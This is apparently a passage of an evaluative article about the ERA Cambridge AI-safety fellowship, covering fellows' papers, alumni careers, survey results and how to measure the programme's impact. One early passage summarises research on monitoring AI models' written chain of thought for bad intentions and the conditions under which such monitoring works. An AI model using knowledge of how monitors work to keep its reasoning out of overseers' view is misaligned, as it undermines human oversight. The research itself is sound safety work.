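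Charnock and colleagues then proposed three levels of access. At the lowest, evaluators can only put questions to the model and read its output, with minimal background information. The middle level adds a limited view of the model's internals, such as the probabilities it gives to possible next words. At the highest, evaluators can examine the model fully and fine-tune it, which may suit a model with a sudden jump in capabilities. The levels give evaluators and companies a common vocabulary, but the researchers matched them to the code's standards themselves, and a regulator could interpret the code differently. They also argue that companies can manage the security risks, relying heavily on practice in other industries. Jake Charnock and O'Brien are both listed under "ERA Cambridge", but it is unclear whether they wrote the paper as fellows. Charnock has also been a fellow of another programme,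 MATS, and is now an ERA research manager.

Many models write out their reasoning, called a chain of thought, before they answer, and a monitor can read this text for signs of bad intentions. Jacob Davies co-wrote *Transparency Disclosures for Chain-of-Thought Monitorability* (Davies and Bearman, 2026), on what companies should publish so that others can tell whether this monitoring still works. Davies and Bearman say monitoring depends on five conditions. The model must need written reasoning for hard tasks, the text must be readable, and it must reflect what the model actually computes. The monitor must catch harmful behaviour, and do so better than it could by watching only the model's actions.

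Davies and Bearman scored 21 possible indicators for usefulness and practicality and chose one for each condition. They then checked what OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind had published up to mid-October 2026. No company had reported all five indicators, but each indicator had been reported by at least one company, so they concluded that full reporting was feasible. They also hoped that publicity would push companies to keep reasoning readable, but they reported that OpenAI had disclosed a "substantial decrease" in the monitorability of GPT-6 Astra and released the model anyway. They acknowledged that pressure on a company's reputation may not be enough.

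The clearest credit to ERA is a footnote in this paper, which says that Davies did the work while taking part in the fellowship. ERA's *Our Winter 2026 Fellows* lists him in the cohort that finished in March. The paper took much longer than the eight-week fellowship. Davies and Oliver Guest circulated a first version in July, after a workshop at the machine learning conference ICML had accepted it, and the expanded version followed in November.

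### The trouble with counting papers

ERA's public list of "some of our fellows' research" has nine works, two from the 2023 cohort and seven from 2024. It includes none of the papers from 2025 and 2026 described above. The 2024 works involve nine of that year's 28 fellows, but others may also have published, since the list is only a selection. ERA also says that many alumni have gone on to publish in places such as NeurIPS, a leading machine learning conference, but doesn't give a number.

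A complete list would still be hard to interpret, because several programmes can claim the same paper. ERA counts *Welfare Diplomacy*, but Hannah Erlebach did her part of it as a summer fellow at the Center on Long-Term Risk, which could count it too. Counting papers would also give a short policy survey the same weight as a year of experiments.

CERI put 14 of the 19 talks from the 2022 symposium online and left out the other five, citing "infohazards or other reasons". An infohazard is true information that could do harm if it spread, and a fellow who found something dangerous would be right to publish less. But infohazards may not be the reason for every omission, since one of the missing talks was about complying with the EU's AI Act.

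CERI said in 2022 that its theory of change relied more on training fellows for useful careers than on the direct effect of their summer work. ERA likewise says its alumni gain skills, knowledge and networks. It lets fellows decide whether to publish, and their final written work can even be a strategy for founding a new organisation. A fellow who learns in ten weeks that research does not suit them may have made good use of the programme without publishing anything.

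## Where alumni go, and how much the fellowship changes

ERA published a theory of change for its fellowship in the summer of 2023. Moritz von Knebel, who wrote it with two other people, asked the following year whether there would be a new one. The fellowship was meant to recruit promising early-career people, improve their research skills, introduce them to experts and let them test their fit for the work through a real project. More of them would then go into research on existential risk and stay there. ERA said that it could "counterfactually impact their career trajectories" in this way, so by its own standard the fellowship has to change what alumni would have done without it.

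ERA also assumed that more and better research would lower the risk of catastrophe. It accepted that people could dispute this assumption and left it out of the analysis, but it rated its confidence in eight others.

| Assumption | ERA's confidence | Main evidence ERA gave |
|---|---|---|
| People want and need such a fellowship | High | Talks with funders and other organisers, more than 600 applications |
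| ERA has the money, staff and facilities | High | Two earlier rounds, successful fundraising |
| Fellows are keen to learn | High | At least 81% made learning a top priority before they arrived |
| Networking leads to collaboration | High | Earlier fellows valued networking most, studies of other fields |
| Projects suit the fellows | Medium | Help with proposals, individually chosen mentors |
| A project helps fellows judge their fit for research | Medium | Earlier fellows valued this, studies of internships |
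| Researchers and policymakers will engage with fellows | Medium | The range of speakers ERA attracted |
| Fellows stay in the field | Low | Personal contact and "rough googling" |

ERA was least confident about the outcome the programme exists to produce. It rated its confidence "low", but explained that this reflected a lack of evidence rather than serious doubt. It guessed that about 80% of earlier fellows were still doing relevant work, including community-building, and that about 60% were doing direct research. CERI had 34 fellows in total across 2021 and 2022, so those percentages would be roughly 27 and 20 people. Most of the fellows were still studying for degrees, so it was too early to say much about their careers.

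The high rating for networking is doubtful evidence of a lasting effect, because fellows who say that meeting people was the best part of their summer have not necessarily gone on to work with those people.

ERA also saw a problem with its idea of success, because it was happy whether a fellow went into the field or chose another way of doing good. It asked whether anyone could reliably tell real success from "simply rationalising all positive outcomes".

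### What fellows reported in 2022

The most detailed evidence on how a summer changes fellows comes from the last CERI round, in 2022. CERI and two similar programmes, SERI at Stanford and CHERI in Switzerland, asked their fellows the same questions at the start, middle and end of the summer. Of the 78 fellows, 68 answered at least one survey, 50 answered the last and 20 answered all three. Fellows used a code instead of their names, and the organisers could match only 25 people's final answers to their first ones. The person who analysed the results had helped design CERI's application process but did not run the fellowship day to day.

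At the start, fellows put their chance of spending at least five years in a job closely related to existential risk at about 80% on average. That estimate did not measurably rise over the summer, but it had little room to, and a fellowship can help people get the jobs they already want without changing their plans. Still, ERA's later guess that 80% of alumni were doing relevant work is close to the fellows' initial estimate. The two figures measure different things, but comparing them gives no sign that the summer kept people in the field who would otherwise have left.

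The Swiss fellows started out less committed and changed more. Four of them became much less likely to expect such a career, but the largest increase was also in the Swiss group. CHERI, which had about 80 applications to Cambridge's 650, deliberately took some people new to the subject because it hoped to make more difference to them. An organiser of the University of Chicago's fellowship, which used its own survey, reported a dramatic rise in newcomers' familiarity with existential risk and in how important they thought it was. CERI may have had little effect on its fellows' career plans because it chose people who had already made them.

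Fellows also said in the survey what they would have done without a place. The most common answers were an internship in an unrelated field, research or study on their own, something unrelated to their careers, and a job in effective altruism that did not concern existential risk. So the programmes probably changed what many fellows did that summer, but fellows can only guess at the effect on what they were doing two years later.

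Fellows' comfort with taking on a year-long research project barely changed. Many became slightly more comfortable, and a few became much less so. All three programmes were research programmes, but in each, comfort with entrepreneurial projects, such as starting an organisation, rose more than comfort with research. Yet fellows named learning to do research as one of the most valuable parts of the summer. On average, they rated their gain in skill 5.7 out of 10, where 5 meant the gain from an academic internship of similar length. They may have become better at research while discovering how hard it is, or they may have overrated what they learned. The survey did not include their mentors, who could have given an outside view.

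Networking ranked high too. Fellows who attended at least partly in person finished the programme with about ten people they would feel comfortable asking for a career favour, while fully remote fellows had about four. Almost all the Cambridge fellows attended in person throughout, which may explain why they rated their enjoyment about one point out of ten higher than the others did. Nearly all the Stanford fellows credited themselves with less than half of their project idea, whereas most Cambridge fellows credited themselves with more than half, which fits the independence ERA wants its fellows to have.

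Enjoyment is a poor guide to benefit, though. One Cambridge fellow reported losing 200 hours to organisational problems and rated their gain in research skill at 1 out of 10, but still gave the programme 7 for enjoyment. In ERA's own 2023 survey, fellows rated their satisfaction with the knowledge they had gained at 8.4, which is a good score but does not measure how much they learned.

### Fellowships after the fellowship

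Christopher Clay later used the profiles of 647 alumni of nine AI safety and governance fellowships to find out what they did next, and published the results as *Where do AI Safety Fellows go?* The table compares ERA with three of the others: the Centre for the Governance of AI (GovAI), a research organisation with its own fellowships; MATS, the largest of the nine programmes; and Talos, which focuses on placing people in jobs.

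| Programme | Alumni in the data | Did another fellowship before | Did another fellowship after |
|---|---|---|---|
| ERA | 84 | 8 (9.5%) | 17 (20.2%) |
| GovAI | 118 | 15 (12.7%) | 12 (10.2%) |
| MATS | 218 | 33 (15.1%) | 15 (6.9%) |
| Talos | 62 | 11 (17.7%) | 12 (19.4%) |
| All nine | 647 | 80 (12.4%) | 72 (11.1%) |

Clay concluded that ERA might be an earlier-stage programme that feeds the others. This surprised him because he considered it about as prestigious and competitive as most of them. He counted 13 direct links between ERA and GovAI, and no pair of programmes in the data had more. The links include moves in both directions, but only eight ERA fellows had done any fellowship beforehand, so at least five of the 13 were probably moves from ERA to GovAI.

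The numbers are small. At the average rate, nine of ERA's alumni would have gone on to further fellowships, instead of 17. Clay could also include only people who mentioned their fellowship on LinkedIn, and he thought people were less likely to list junior programmes. That would make ERA fellows look newer to the field than they were. But someone who had applied to several of the programmes agreed with him about the order, and thought MATS and GovAI expected more knowledge of the field than ERA did.

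Clay thought it inefficient that more than a tenth of all alumni did a second fellowship. A commenter replied that a fellowship in effect provides money and mentoring for a career change, which might take some people three months and others six. Both could be right about ERA, since fellows in a programme for people at an early stage would be more likely to need a second fellowship. Finding out whether the second fellowship was wasteful would require comparing the jobs people got after one fellowship and after two, which Clay did not do. Either way, ERA shares the credit for many of its alumni's jobs with another programme.

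Clay also estimated that about 80% of alumni across the nine fellowships were working in AI safety. He made this estimate quickly, using AI tools and his own judgement, and said he had no formal definition of AI safety work. He did not give a separate rate for ERA. When a commenter asked how many alumni had joined the companies building the most advanced models, he put the share at about 4.5%, not counting those on safety teams. People who think these companies are creating the risk might count such jobs against a fellowship.

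### The alumni on ERA's website

ERA names 27 alumni of the 200 or more people it says it has supported. It lists four at GovAI, three at the UK AI Security Institute and two at RAND. Another, Catherine Brewer, works at Coefficient Giving, the fellowship's main known funder. The list also includes von Knebel, ERA's former associate director, but ERA doesn't say there whether he was ever a fellow. Because ERA chose these people for their work on risks from advanced AI, the list is good evidence that fellows can get such jobs, but it doesn't show how many do.

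Some of the entries are probably out of date. None of the four people ERA lists at GovAI was on GovAI's *Team* page in November 2026, although that page may leave out people on short fellowships. The page did include Hanna Pálya, a 2022 CERI fellow who is missing from ERA's list.

ERA also publishes 12 testimonials, all favourable. In one, a 2023 fellow writes that without the fellowship "it's highly likely that I would not be working in my current position". The quotation is now anonymous, but an older version of ERA's page credits it to Iyngkarran Kumar. He gave it in 2023, when he was about to start as a research assistant at the Transformative Futures Institute. ERA now lists him at GovAI, so he has apparently left the position he was referring to. His statement is one of the clearest claims of counterfactual impact by any fellow, but it covers only his first position after the programme.

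ERA first published Kumar's comment in October 2023, in a set of six alumni stories. It warned that the stories were not proof of impact and that readers should not treat the six as a representative sample. Five months later, however, it cited the stories to defend its decision to take only AI projects.

### Two careers

Claire Dennis is the only person in ERA's current "Alumni Spotlight". ERA writes that she joined the 2023 fellowship after a master's at Princeton, became a research scholar at GovAI and now works on AI governance at Microsoft. It also writes that she called the fellowship a turning point. The Oxford Martin School profile *Claire Dennis* confirms the GovAI post. None of the independent profiles mentions Microsoft, but they may be older than that job.

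Dennis was already well qualified when she arrived. According to *Claire Dennis*, a profile on the OECD's AI policy website from just before the fellowship, she had been an American diplomat in El Salvador, worked on strategic planning in the UN Secretary-General's office, and advised governments and companies on using AI against climate change. ERA's spotlight on her leaves out the diplomatic and UN jobs. With her background, she might well have entered international AI governance without ERA.

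ERA says that Dennis "led the International Report on AI Safety" at GovAI, which is probably wrong. The British government commissioned the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio to chair that report, according to its *International AI Safety Report* notice. Stephen Clare and Carina Prunkl were lead writers of the latest edition, *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), which does not name Dennis among the contributors. ERA may have confused the report with a paper about it. Dennis was joint lead author of *The Future of International Scientific Assessments of AI's Risks* (Pouget, Dennis and colleagues, 2024), which examined how countries could reach a shared scientific understanding of those risks.

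That paper offers some support for ERA's belief that networking leads to collaboration. One of its 24 authors is Carlos Ignacio Gutierrez, almost certainly the Carlos Gutierrez who had mentored Dennis at ERA the year before. Dennis had also written her fellowship paper with a collaborator from the UN University, and she later became a non-resident adviser at its policy research centre, according to UNU-CPR's *Claire Dennis*. These connections are easier to trace to the fellowship than her job at GovAI.

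Pálya took longer to move into AI. CSER's *CERI Fellows 2022* (2022) describes her project with Oscar Delaney on screening DNA orders, and she joined ERA's staff in 2023. According to GovAI's *Hanna Palya*, she later worked on DNA screening at Fourth Eon Biosecurity and the Centre for Long-Term Resilience while doing doctoral research on public health at the University of Warwick. She was a GovAI winter fellow from January to April 2026, as GovAI's *UK Winter Fellowship 2026 Wrap-Up* (2026) shows, and is now a research scholar there, studying how AI could add to biological threats.

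She worked for several years on the subject of her summer project, as ERA's theory of change predicts. But she had a degree in biology and philosophy and may have been interested in the subject before she applied. Her GovAI profile does not mention CERI or ERA. She is also an example of a fellow who did a second fellowship before getting a research post, though more than three years passed between the two.

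### Why placements do not measure impact

In a September 2025 job advertisement, ERA claimed "high counterfactual impact" on the careers of the people it had supported, but gave no figures. Laura Thomas-Walters, an evaluation specialist new to AI safety, looked for evidence of such impact from 17 training and research programmes, including ERA. *Do AI safety talent programmes work?* (Thomas-Walters, 2026) reports that none had published a comparison with rejected applicants or any other control group. None had specified before a round began which outcomes it would measure, and only two had published response rates for the surveys behind their claims.

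Like ERA's former climate manager, Thomas-Walters thought that a fellow might have got the same placement without the fellowship, and that the employer might otherwise have hired someone about as good. Alumni can offer an opinion on the first point but usually know little about the second, so assessing it requires asking employers. She also cited an estimate that 2,000 to 2,500 people would finish research fellowships in 2026. With so many junior candidates, an employer who lost one could often find another.

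She proposed comparing applicants who just got in with those who just missed out, by checking how many in each group worked full-time on AI safety 18 months later. The two groups should be similar at the start because selectors can't reliably distinguish between people so close to the cut-off. Many rejected applicants will have found other fellowships or jobs, but this is an advantage, because accepted fellows would have had the same alternatives.

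ERA has had the material for such a study since at least 2023, when it scored 80 interviewed applicants and accepted 31 people. It would need the applicants' consent or another legal basis to use the scores for this. The larger difficulty is that the cohorts are small. Suppose that 60% of 30 fellows and 50% of 30 near misses were working in the field after 18 months. The ten-point gap would be a difference of three people, with a standard error of about 13 points, so chance could easily produce it. ERA would have to combine several rounds or pool its data with other programmes, as Thomas-Walters recommended.

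An organiser of ML4Good, a training programme, argued in reply that most of the impact comes from a few exceptional participants, who would never be close to the cut-off. If so, even a large study comparing marginal applicants could show almost no effect from a programme that did a great deal for its best fellows. Other commenters pointed out that programmes can also help by getting people into jobs sooner or by saving employers the work of screening candidates. Researchers could measure some of this, for example by comparing how long fellows and near misses took to find their first job in the field.

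ERA intended to study its own impact. In its theory of change, it mentioned stricter internal targets and promised details in a later post on impact evaluation. By October 2023 it said only that an in-house evaluation was under way and that it "might publish it in the future". It does not appear to have published it. Its main funder, Coefficient Giving, may know more. Ryan Kidd of MATS wrote, in response to Thomas-Walters, that Coefficient Giving had done several detailed, unpublished investigations of MATS, and that he expected it had done the same for its other large grantees.
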